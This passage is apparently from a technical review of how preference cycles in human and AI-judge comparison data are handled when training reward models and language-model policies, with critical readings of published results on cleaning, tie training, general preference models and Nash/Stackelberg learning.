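The judge trained on the cleaned data placed 50.50% of responses in intransitive components, compared with 64.28% for the judge trained on the raw data. The version of the study published in 2026 reports a 13.8% reduction, which matches the difference in percentage points; the relative reduction is 21%. Having less training data does not explain the improvement, because a judge trained with a random 20% of the data removed did about as well as the one trained on all the raw data.

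Agreement with human preferences rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, and this result has no random-removal control. Even with 10,000 test comparisons, each figure would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the increase is weak evidence that the judge became more accurate.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Yu and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with one another on 34.4% of the discarded data and 52.6% of the cleaned data. The original verdicts matched human judgments on 51.2% of the discarded data and 80.6% of the cleaned data. Many of the discarded verdicts therefore predicted people's preferences poorly, which supports removing them. But annotators also disagree when their tastes differ, and all the verdicts came from an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to cycles in human choices.

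REPAIR, a method from Liu, Guo and colleagues, estimates a ranking from the noisy data and then generates new comparisons that agree with it. In the running example, the ranking A, B, C would produce "A over C", although most annotators chose C. The researchers report that models trained this way are more consistent, still agree with human preferences, and work better in sorting algorithms that use a language model to compare items.

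Their tests of existing judges are further evidence that a more consistent judge can be less accurate. Judges with fewer cycles were more likely to repeat their verdict when asked ten times. Agreement with people was more closely related to whether a verdict stayed the same when the order of the two responses was swapped. On summaries, Mistral-7B produced fewer cycles than DeepSeek-V2 but agreed with people on only 63.6% of pairs, compared with 72.7% for DeepSeek-V2.

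### Reward models

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million comparisons selected from 40 million. Their procedure looks for comparisons that conflict with a reward model, which catches cycles indirectly because no set of scores can fit every comparison in a cycle.

In the first stage, people verify a small set of comparisons, using search engines and other tools to check facts and code. The researchers train a reward model and find the comparisons it gets wrong. Several language models then relabel similar comparisons, guided by examples that people have labelled. In the second stage, which involves no people, a comparison keeps its label if the reward model gives the labelled winner more than a 50% chance. Otherwise, the language models label it again.

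Suppose the reward model scores A above B and B above C in the running example. The labels "A over B" and "B over C" pass, while "C over A" goes to the language models, which may confirm or reverse it. The researchers also use a stricter filter, which keeps a comparison only if its label agrees with a second reward model trained on human-verified data alone. The comparisons it keeps cannot form a cycle, so this filter breaks genuine cycles as well as mistaken ones.

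In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unselected comparisons did not improve on the first reward model, but adding comparisons selected this way did. The researchers also reversed labels in the discarded data and put those comparisons back, which raised their best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels were therefore probably wrong, at least by the standards of those benchmarks.

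Human checking raised scores the most. In one round, relabelling by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human curation. In a separate test with a starting score of 71.0, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. When annotators also had written criteria and tools for checking facts, the gain was 3.2 points. These figures cover all kinds of conflict, not just cycles, but they suggest that a developer who finds a cycle should ask annotators again, with better information, before repairing it automatically.

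### Policies and broken cycles

*Voting with the Graph* removes cycles from the rewards used to train a policy. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The method computes the rewards as follows:

1. An AI judge compares every pair of responses, and each win becomes an arrow.
2. A greedy procedure puts the responses in order. Responses with no losses go to the front and responses with no wins go to the back. If there are none of either, the response with the most wins minus losses goes next. The procedure then repeats with the responses that remain.
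3. The method removes every arrow that points from a later response to an earlier one.
4. Each response's reward is its number of wins minus its number of losses among the remaining arrows.

The argument for removing these arrows is that arrows on many cycles are more likely to be errors. Suppose the responses have a true order and each verdict is correct with probability p. A wrong verdict that puts a low response above a high one forms a cycle with a given response between them if the other two verdicts are correct, which has probability p². A correct verdict forms such a cycle only if both other verdicts are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². With a response outside that range, the probability is p(1 − p) whether the verdict is correct or wrong. If p is 0.9, these probabilities are 81%, 1% and 9%. In the example of nine responses, the wrong verdict is on seven cycles of three, and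 every other verdict is on at most one.

The argument does not work for errors between neighbours in the ranking, because no response lies between them. Like the fewest-reversals method, it also can't identify the error in a cycle of three on its own. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses and only random errors, 85% of the removed arrows were errors, compared with 20% of all arrows.

The table shows the rewards in the running example if the procedure removes C over A:

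| Response | Wins minus losses, all arrows | After removing C over A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | −3 | −3 |

If all the arrows are kept, A, B and C tie. *Voting with the Graph* criticises win rates for producing such uninformative ties. The criticism has some merit in this kind of training, because if the group contained only A, B and C, each would have the average reward and the policy would learn nothing from them.

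But the method breaks this tie arbitrarily. Once D is at the back, A, B and C have one win and one loss each, so the result depends on which response the program picks first. If it picked B, B would get a reward of 2 and A would get 0. The policy would learn from the group, but what it learned would depend on the order in which the responses were stored.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts from real chat logs, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They then tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, using GPT-4.1 to grade the responses. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five runs.

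| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Greedy removal of links | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
| Hodge decomposition | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Elo ratings, as used in chess | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| Win rates, with cycles left in | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Removal of a random link from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reversal of a random link in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| A score from 1 to 10 for each response, without comparisons | 48.4 ± 0.9 |
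| No further training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |

Comparing win rates with greedy removal comes closest to testing tying against breaking, because win rates tie the items in an isolated three-item cycle, as contraction does. The two methods differ by 1.3 points, which could be chance with five runs each (p ≈ 0.09). Greedy removal and Hodge decomposition differ by much less than the variation between runs.

Other results favour greedy removal more clearly. It beat win rates by 0.8 to 1.7 points with all four judge prompts tested. On the first turn of MT-Bench conversations, it scored 8.06 out of 10 against 7.58, with standard deviations of about 0.1.

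Removing cycles may not have caused these gains. In a group without cycles, the greedy procedure removes nothing, so if win rates count a tie as half a win, the two rewards are identical once training standardises them. The whole gain would then have to come from groups with cycles. With the main prompt, this judge produced cycles in only 6.7% of sets of four benchmark responses, although larger groups or more similar responses would produce more. If the two rewards treat ties differently, that could also explain part of the gap. Removing a random link did no better than leaving the cycles in, even though the greedy choice in a cycle of three is as arbitrary as a random one. I think the results fit a modest benefit from breaking larger cycles, but they are not evidence against treating a cycle of three as a tie.

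The reversal method picks a link at random. If a cycle of three contains one error, that link is correct two times out of three, so reversing it usually adds a second error. This may explain the poor result for reversed links, which according to the paper confirms that cycles come largely from random uncertainty. Reversal worked for Liu, Zeng and colleagues because they had evidence about which labels were wrong.

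Several judges can also supply such evidence. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues weight each arrow by adding up the verdicts of three small language models. A similar greedy procedure then breaks the cycles while trying to remove as little total weight as possible. The researchers applied this to eight responses for each of 5,000 instructions and fine-tuned a policy on the top-ranked responses.

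On AlpacaEval, the policy's win rate was 53.50%, compared with 50% for the model before fine-tuning and 47.10% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen responses. These results don't isolate the effect of removing the cycles, because no policy was trained on the combined verdicts with the cycles left in. Hu and colleagues did test both versions without training, by using the judges to pick the best of ten answers. Averaged over five benchmarks, the chosen answers scored 56.98% with the cycles removed and 54.87% with them left in. Most of these benchmarks have objectively right answers, so a cycle there must involve an error or a needless choice between equally correct answers. The same gain might not appear where people's tastes differ.

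### Policies and true ties

Ties can also help a policy when the responses really are equally good. In *Beyond Pairs*, the tied classes come from checking the answers. Solutions to a maths problem are right or wrong, and programs belong to the same class if they pass the same fraction of tests. If sᵢ is the policy's implicit score for response i, the loss for that response is

−sᵢ + log(Σ e^sₖ),

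where the sum covers response i and every response in a lower class, but no others in its own class.

The policy wrote eight responses per problem. The table compares this method with PRO, which forces all eight into a strict order. The comparison leaves out the method's optional use of known correct solutions.

| Benchmark | Tied classes | Strict order |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 92.4% | 88.8% |
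| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 87.4% | 82.3% |
| APPS (programming) | 72.9% | 68.8% |

These results are good evidence against inventing an order among equally correct answers, although the two methods also differ in how they compare responses from different classes. A developer could use the same loss for cycles that have been merged into ties, which would amount to deleting the ties. But the experiments contain no cycles, and the paper does not test noisy human preferences.

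Tie training uses ties to stop a model from relying on irrelevant features. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) defines a tie as a pair of responses with the same relevant features but different irrelevant ones, such as two equally accurate answers of different lengths. Drawing on Moya et al. (2026), it explains that DPO can learn to favour length even with unlimited data, either because winners are longer on average or because length is correlated with a relevant feature, such as accuracy. Moya et al. add ties to the data and choose the winner of each at random.

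Suppose a model adds 0.01 to an answer's score for every word, and one of two equally good answers is 100 words longer. The longer answer then scores 1 point higher. With balanced labels, the average loss on this pair is 0.81, compared with 0.69 if length had no weight. Both answers have the same relevant features, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the weight on length.

Moya et al. tested the effect of adding ties to the training data of a small language model that chose between hotels. In the training data, irrelevant details such as street numbers were almost perfectly correlated with quality. When the test reversed that correlation, accuracy was 64% after ordinary DPO. It rose to 87% when the researchers added ties between hotels that differed greatly in the irrelevant details, but only to 77% when they added the same number of ties between hotels that differed little. Accuracy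 on ordinary test questions hardly changed. Because the number of added ties was the same, extra data alone doesn't explain the benefit. The data were synthetic, however.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) marks the response in the usually losing style as the winner in every tie and gives these pairs a weight of p/(1 − p). If p is the share of ordinary preferences in the data, this makes the average difference in style between winners and losers zero. With 80% ordinary preferences, each tie gets a weight of 4. The paper does not compare this method with random labels.

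These benefits depend on the ties being true. If a developer merges the nine responses in the earlier example into a tie, the best and the worst are treated as equal, although they differ mainly in quality. Balanced labels on that pair then reduce the weight on quality, just as they reduce the weight on length in a true tie.

Merging a bare cycle of three into ties with balanced labels has no effect on DPO training, because DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the cycle and the ties the same total loss. Developers who want to try training on ties can more safely use ties that annotators report. Letting annotators report ties also avoids the distorted estimates of preference strength that Liu, Ge and Zhu attribute to forced choices.

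### The missing comparison

To compare these methods directly, researchers could train the same reward model on five versions of the same human comparisons. The first would leave the raw votes unchanged, the second would merge every cycle into ties, the third would break every cycle at its weakest link, and the fourth would delete every comparison on a cycle. The fifth would delete as many comparisons as the fourth, but at random, to control for the amount of data. Researchers would train the model several times on each version and test it on human choices held out of training.

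The choice of score would affect the result. In the running example, suppose new annotators choose between A, B and C in the same proportions as before, and each pair appears equally often in the test. The table shows how many of their choices each set of scores would predict.

| Scores | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| A, B and C tied, with guesses at random | 50% |
| A above B above C | 60% |
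| C above A above B | 53% |
| B above C above A | 50% |

Breaking the cycle is therefore the better choice for accuracy, because none of the three ways of doing so is worse than a tie, but the tie can have a lower average loss. A reward model that ranked the responses A, B, C and gave each neighbouring preference a probability of 90% would have an average loss of 1.36 on these choices, compared with 0.69 for the tie. The test should report both measures.

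It should also report results for pairs inside cycles separately, since cycles may be too rare to affect the overall average much. If two reward models disagree on 30% of those pairs and one is right five percentage points more often, about 900 held-out choices would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The training data would need several votes per pair or cycles within larger sets of responses, because the test could not distinguish the raw and contracted versions of an isolated cycle of three responses with one vote per pair.

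## Training experiments that keep cycles

Merging, breaking and deleting cycles all make the data fit a model that gives each response a single score. A developer can instead train a model that represents cycles, then train a policy on its pairwise predictions.

A model that takes two responses together as input can represent any cycle, but it must be run separately on every pair, and its choice may depend on their order. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that avoids both problems. It processes each response once, as an ordinary reward model does, but assigns it several numbers instead of one.

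### How vectors form a cycle

In the smallest version, each response gets two numbers, which we can draw as a vector from the centre of a circle. If A has the numbers (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the model computes

s(A, B) = a₂b₁ − a₁b₂,

and the logistic formula turns s(A, B) into the chance that people prefer A. Swapping A and B only changes the sign (the product is antisymmetric), so the order of presentation cannot affect the verdict. When both vectors have length one, s(A, B) is the sine of the angle from B to A. A therefore beats B whenever A is less than half a turn ahead of B.

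Suppose C points to 0°, B to 120° and A to 240°. A is 120° ahead of B, B is 120° ahead of C, and C is 120° ahead of A because 240° plus 120° completes the circle. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so the model predicts that 70% prefer A to B, 70% B to C and 70% C to A.

Unequal lengths allow unequal percentages. If A, B and C keep these angles but have lengths of 0.56, 1.74 and 0.41, the model gives exactly the 70%, 65% and 55% of the running example. Zhang and colleagues fix every length at one and let the prompt set the overall scale. With that restriction, two numbers per response cannot quite fit these three percentages, but four can. They prove that 2k numbers per response can represent any pattern of preferences among k responses.

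The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the first number is always 1 and the second is the response's score, so s(A, B) is the difference between the two scores.

### Adding a score to the cycle

Two numbers per response cannot represent the whole running example, because D loses to A, B and C. The vectors for all three would have to lie within the half turn ahead of D, and vectors within a single half turn cannot form a cycle. The same problem arises when one response beats every member of a cycle.

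*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* therefore adds an ordinary score r to the product. In its hybrid reward-cyclic model, the logistic formula is applied to

r(A) − r(B) + s(A, B).

This uses the same idea as the Hodge decomposition, with the scores supplying the ranking and the product supplying the cycle. In the running example, the model matches all six percentages if we give A, B and C a score of 1.39 and D a score of 0, keep the three vectors from before, and give D a vector of length zero. The trained version also fixes the vectors' lengths at one, so it would only approximate the percentages.

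The paper argues that more dimensions cannot fully replace the score, because for some cycles no response can beat every member. But the proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, and the paper shows elsewhere that four numbers per response can represent a cycle of any length together with a response that beats every member. The score is therefore better understood as a shortcut that makes the ranking easier to learn.

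### Cycles that researchers built

To test their model, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt where A was rated higher than B on one criterion, B higher than C on another, and C higher than A on a third. They labelled each pair by its own criterion, without telling the model which one. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances. They trained models based on Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, on these datasets for 50 passes.

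| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley–Terry | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Scores can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, or 67%, so three of the four Bradley–Terry results are close to the best that any scores could achieve. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing. The 100% result is weak evidence about new prompts, because the test used different pairs from the same dataset as training.

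*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* made the task harder by adding a fourth response that beats the other three on all the chosen criteria. Three of the six pairs then involve the dominant response, and the other three form the cycle. Both kinds of model learned in two stages:

1. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% as they learned which response was dominant. A model that gets those three pairs right and guesses on the other three scores exactly 75%.
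2. Accuracy then rose from 75% towards 100% as they learned the cycle.

The hybrid model finished the first stage sooner and ended with higher accuracy than the general preference model with four numbers per response. With only two numbers per response, the general preference model failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

These experiments show that the models can learn cycles that researchers put in the data, but not that cycles in ordinary annotations are worth learning. The researchers' cycles are free of noise and would disappear if a developer separated the data by criterion.

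Zhang and colleagues also offer two examples from UltraFeedback as cycles that occur without any change of criterion. In the first, three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi:

| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.50 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.25 |

They suggest that some evaluators would prefer A to B, others B to C, and others C to A, but nobody compared the responses this way, and the ratings do not support these preferences. C has the highest average and is rated higher than B on three of the four criteria. In the second example, about a school cooking competition, the supposed cycle has A preferred to B, although B is rated higher on three criteria.

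### Gains on ordinary data

The better test is whether these models predict ordinary preferences more accurately. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trained all three kinds of model on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2. The table gives accuracy in percent, on average and on the benchmark's Ties subset. Each question in that subset has several right answers, and a good model should rank them all above the wrong ones without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

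| Model (numbers per response) | Gemma-2B-it: average | Ties | Llama-3.1-8B: average | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry (1) | 55.93 | 37.25 | 70.10 | 73.53 |
| General preference (2) | 55.32 | 38.24 | 70.08 | 71.57 |
| General preference (4) | 56.40 | 37.25 | 69.69 | 73.53 |
| Hybrid (2 + 1) | 57.63 | 39.22 | 70.95 | 74.51 |

With Gemma-2B-it, the hybrid model beat the best alternative by 1.23 percentage points. Scores on the Ties subset move in steps of 0.98 points, which implies about 102 test items, so the model's lead over the best alternative there is a single item with either base model. The paper nevertheless treats this lead as evidence that the model handles complex preferences well.

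Small design choices moved the averages by similar amounts. The hybrid model has a gate that adjusts the weight of the cyclic part for each prompt, and removing it lowered the Gemma model's accuracy by 1.14 points. In the larger Llama version, with four numbers plus a score, removing the gate raised accuracy by 0.37 points, and letting the vectors vary in length raised it by 0.58. The paper gives one result per configuration, so we can't tell how much of any difference comes from chance variation between training runs.

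The measured advantage also depends on the baseline. On the original RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues report 80.33% for the general preference model with two numbers per response and 74.85% for Bradley–Terry, both based on Gemma-2B-it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeated the comparison and reported 80.99% and 79.76%. The gap shrank from 5.5 points to 1.2, almost entirely because the new Bradley–Terry model scored higher.

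Even a reliable gain would not have to come from cycles. RewardBench 2 mostly asks a model to pick the one good response out of four, and being able to represent a cycle among the three bad ones earns nothing. The vectors also add flexibility that has nothing to do with cycles. If the first number of every response is positive, we can rewrite the product as

s(A, B) = a₁b₁ × (a₂/a₁ − b₂/b₁).

The response with the larger ratio then always wins, so there are no cycles. But the strength of each preference also depends on a₁b₁, which lets the model fit percentages that Bradley–Terry cannot. A general preference model could therefore do better than Bradley–Terry even on perfectly transitive data.

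There is some evidence that the trained models use this freedom. The cyclic part of the hybrid model is purely cyclic only if its vectors average zero. In the Gemma version they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), and the paper acknowledges that the cyclic part may carry some of the ranking. Researchers could test whether the gains come from cycles by removing every cycle from the training data and retraining the models. If the gains remained, cycles could not be the cause. They could also compare the models on new human votes about pairs that lie on natural cycles, where a model that represents cycles should have its largest advantage.

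### Training a policy on pairwise preferences

A policy needs a different training goal when there is no single reward to maximize. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats training as a game between two policies. As Pásztor and colleagues describe it, each policy's goal is to write responses that people prefer to the other's, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the solution, neither policy can improve by changing its strategy alone. Without the penalty, this solution is the maximal lottery.

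Self-play methods look for the solution with one policy that competes against itself. In self-play preference optimization (SPPO), each round has three steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, five in the experiments below.
2. A preference model estimates how often each response would beat the others.
3. Training makes a response more likely in proportion to e^(η × its average win rate), where η sets the size of the step.

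If the policy starts with an even mix of A, B and C from the running example, their average win rates are 55%, 48% and 47%, so the first round favours A. Once A makes up 80% of the output and B and C 10% each, C has the highest win rate, at 52.5%, because it beats A. Training with a reward model would have kept increasing A's share.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with SPPO and with their own variant, which uses s(A, B) instead of the win rate. After three rounds of SPPO with the smaller preference models, the policy trained with the general preference model had a win rate of 45.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 42.1% for the one trained with Bradley–Terry. Its responses were also longer, averaging 2,498 tokens against 2,136. After the benchmark corrected for length, its win rate was lower, at 36.1% against 40.0%. With their own method and the larger models, average response length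 reached 3,249 tokens for the general preference model, against 1,969 for Bradley–Terry. They suggest that their model may favour thorough answers, but a bias towards length would produce the same results.

The hybrid model did better after correction for length. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. Each column is for a preference model built on a different language model.

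| Preference model and training method | AlpacaEval, Gemma-2B | Arena-Hard, Gemma-2B | AlpacaEval, Llama-8B | Arena-Hard, Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.08 | 40.9 | 40.56 | 43.7 |
| General preference, SPPO | 40.25 | 42.1 | 41.14 | 41.2 |
| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.00 | 43.6 | 40.62 | 44.6 |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.75 | 46.8 | 41.90 | 44.7 |

The gains over Bradley–Terry are clear with the smaller preference model but mostly small with the larger one. The last row is the paper's own training method, which in round t multiplies the score difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the score difference has weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58. The best results thus came from a method that gives the cyclic part less weight than the scores in every round. The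 opposite schedule, which uses only the cyclic part in the first round, reached just 38.66% on AlpacaEval with the larger preference model. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the scores, but the paper does not test a policy trained on the hybrid model's scores alone.

### A leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues have the two policies act in sequence instead of simultaneously. In their method, Stackelberg learning from human feedback, a Leader writes a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to write one that people prefer to the Leader's. The Leader learns to write responses that compare well with the Follower's best reply.

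In the running example, without penalties, the Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The Leader's response would win 45%, 30% and 35% of the votes respectively, so the Leader chooses A. Unlike Nash learning, this method gives a definite first answer despite the cycle.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model in three ways. They compared the resulting policies using a preference model trained on human annotations from HelpSteer2. The table shows how often the preference model preferred each policy's responses.

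| Policy | Against the starting model | Against the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based (RLOO) | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Nash | 72.1% | – |
| Stackelberg Leader | 73.4% | 50.3% |
| Stackelberg Follower | 80.0% | 59.4% |

The Leader and the Nash policy were about equally good. The Follower's advantage requires a second response, but the extra attempt alone does not explain it. When the researchers prompted the Nash policy to improve its own answers, the new versions beat the originals only 49.3% of the time under the preference model, compared with 60.5% for the Follower's revisions of the Leader's answers.

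In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, training raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. But the Follower got worse at following instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Its accuracy on IFEval, which tests this, fell from 67.5% to 61.9%, while the Leader's rose to 71.7%.

These results are useful for the training method, but they do not isolate the effect of cycles. The methods differ in many other ways, and no version of the experiment removed only the cycles from the preference model.

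### What one user sees

A policy that mixes responses has good average properties, but each user usually sees only one response. In the running example, the maximal lottery gives a random user a 33% chance of seeing her favourite. Always answering A would raise that chance to 45%.

The lottery guarantees only that no other policy beats it on average. That is little help to a user whose favourite is B, because they see B only one time in eight.

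Mixing helps more when users can ask again. Pásztor and colleagues consider Condorcet's example with three equal camps, where the Nash policy shows each response a third of the time. Under that policy, a user has a 56% chance of seeing her favourite within two tries and a 70% chance within three. If the later tries come from the Follower, the chances rise to 67% and 100%, because each reply moves one step around the cycle. In the running example, the order would be A, C, B, so a user who wants B would always see it on the third try, whereas three draws from the Nash mixture would include B only 33% of the time.

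The advantage depends on whether the cycle the Follower learned is real. If the majority for C over A was a sampling error, the Follower's first attempted improvement replaces the better response with a worse one. Even when the cycle is real, 45% of users prefer A to its replacement, C.

### Policies that keep circling

Training on a cycle may never settle. When A is common, C gains, then B gains on C, and then A gains on B. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out when this happens for identity preference optimization, a method that rewards a high average win rate. In each round, they set

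new policy ∝ reference policy × e^(β × win rate).

Three settings control the process. β is the strength of the update. λ is the share of comparison responses that come from the current policy instead of a fixed source. α sets how closely the reference policy follows the current one, from 0 (it stays at the starting model) to 1 (it is always the latest policy).

Suppose each response in a cycle of three beats the next with probability ½ + a, and the starting model and the fixed source both use an even mix. The even mix is then the balanced solution, but a policy that starts near it moves away and keeps oscillating if

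α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the policy settles down from any starting point if β, λ and α are small enough. For a cycle of 70% majorities (a = 0.2) with all comparisons drawn from the current policy, the two results give these limits:

| α | Settles if β is below | Oscillates if β is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| 1 | No guarantee | 0 |

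The last row describes an idealized version of SPPO, because each round starts from the latest policy and compares that policy's own responses. This version would therefore oscillate in this example no matter how small its steps were.

Chen and colleagues tested the analysis on scores from HelpSteer, an earlier version of HelpSteer2. They took four responses per prompt, picked a random criterion for each pair and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. Even though the criterion changed at random, they collected only 118 sets with cycles and 4,924 in which preferences were strongly transitive (preferences between responses further apart in the ranking were at least as strong as those between closer ones). In the cyclic sets, larger values of α and βλ produced larger oscillations. These simulations used tables of four responses, so they do not measure how often a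 full language model would behave this way.

One reply is that the theory of self-play already allows for circling. The proofs for SPPO-style methods, including those by Zhang and colleagues and in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the balanced solution. But developers normally release the last policy, and to use the average they would have to store every version and pick one at random for each response. Pásztor and colleagues acknowledge that their method also lacks a guarantee for the last policy, and cite EGPO, a 2025 method, as having one.

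A more practical option is to choose safer settings, such as keeping the reference policy close to the starting model, taking smaller steps, or mixing in responses from a fixed source. The experiments above ran for only three rounds, too few to reveal a lasting oscillation.

Contracting a cycle into a tie sets a to zero, so the condition for oscillation can no longer hold. But Chen and colleagues prove that when preferences are strongly transitive, the same aggressive settings drive the policy towards a single response. Breaking a cycle into a strict order can therefore replace an unstable mixture of responses with a policy that has almost no variety.

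### The cost of comparing pairs

A model that reads two responses together needs 10 readings to compare five responses, or 20 if it reads each pair in both orders. For 16 responses, it needs 120 or 240. The general preference model needs 5 and 16, because it reads each response once and computing the products takes almost no time. The hybrid model is just as efficient. The amount of computation is therefore a good objection to using an AI judge for every pair, but not to representing cycles, although collecting enough votes on every pair is still expensive.

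### Learning noise as if it were structure

Suppose annotators compare three responses, casting one vote per pair, and the votes form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model trained only on these votes gives the responses equal scores. The general preference model can represent the responses as vectors 120° apart and fit all three votes. Zhang and colleagues divide s(A, B) by 0.1 during training, so with unit vectors at these angles, the model would predict each vote with 99.98% confidence.

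If the responses have a true order and each vote is wrong 10% of the time, a new vote on one of these pairs agrees with the old one only 61% of the time. A model that memorized the cycle would still predict more votes correctly than a coin toss, but its average loss would be about 3.4, compared with 0.69 for a tie, because it would be too confident in its predictions.

In practice, the model infers its vectors from the text and uses the same parameters for thousands of prompts. Random errors have no consistent link to the text, so a model that trains on a large dataset for one or two passes should mostly fail to memorize them. Memorization is much more likely after 50 passes over a few hundred examples, as in the experiment with built cycles. Developers can also reduce it by stopping training when the loss on held-out votes begins to rise, or by limiting the number of dimensions.

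None of these safeguards can identify a bias. If annotators or AI judges make errors that follow a pattern in the text, such as overlooking small differences in accuracy but noticing large ones, the resulting cycles will also appear in held-out votes. A flexible model will learn these cycles, and training a policy on its predictions will optimize for them as if they were part of what people want.
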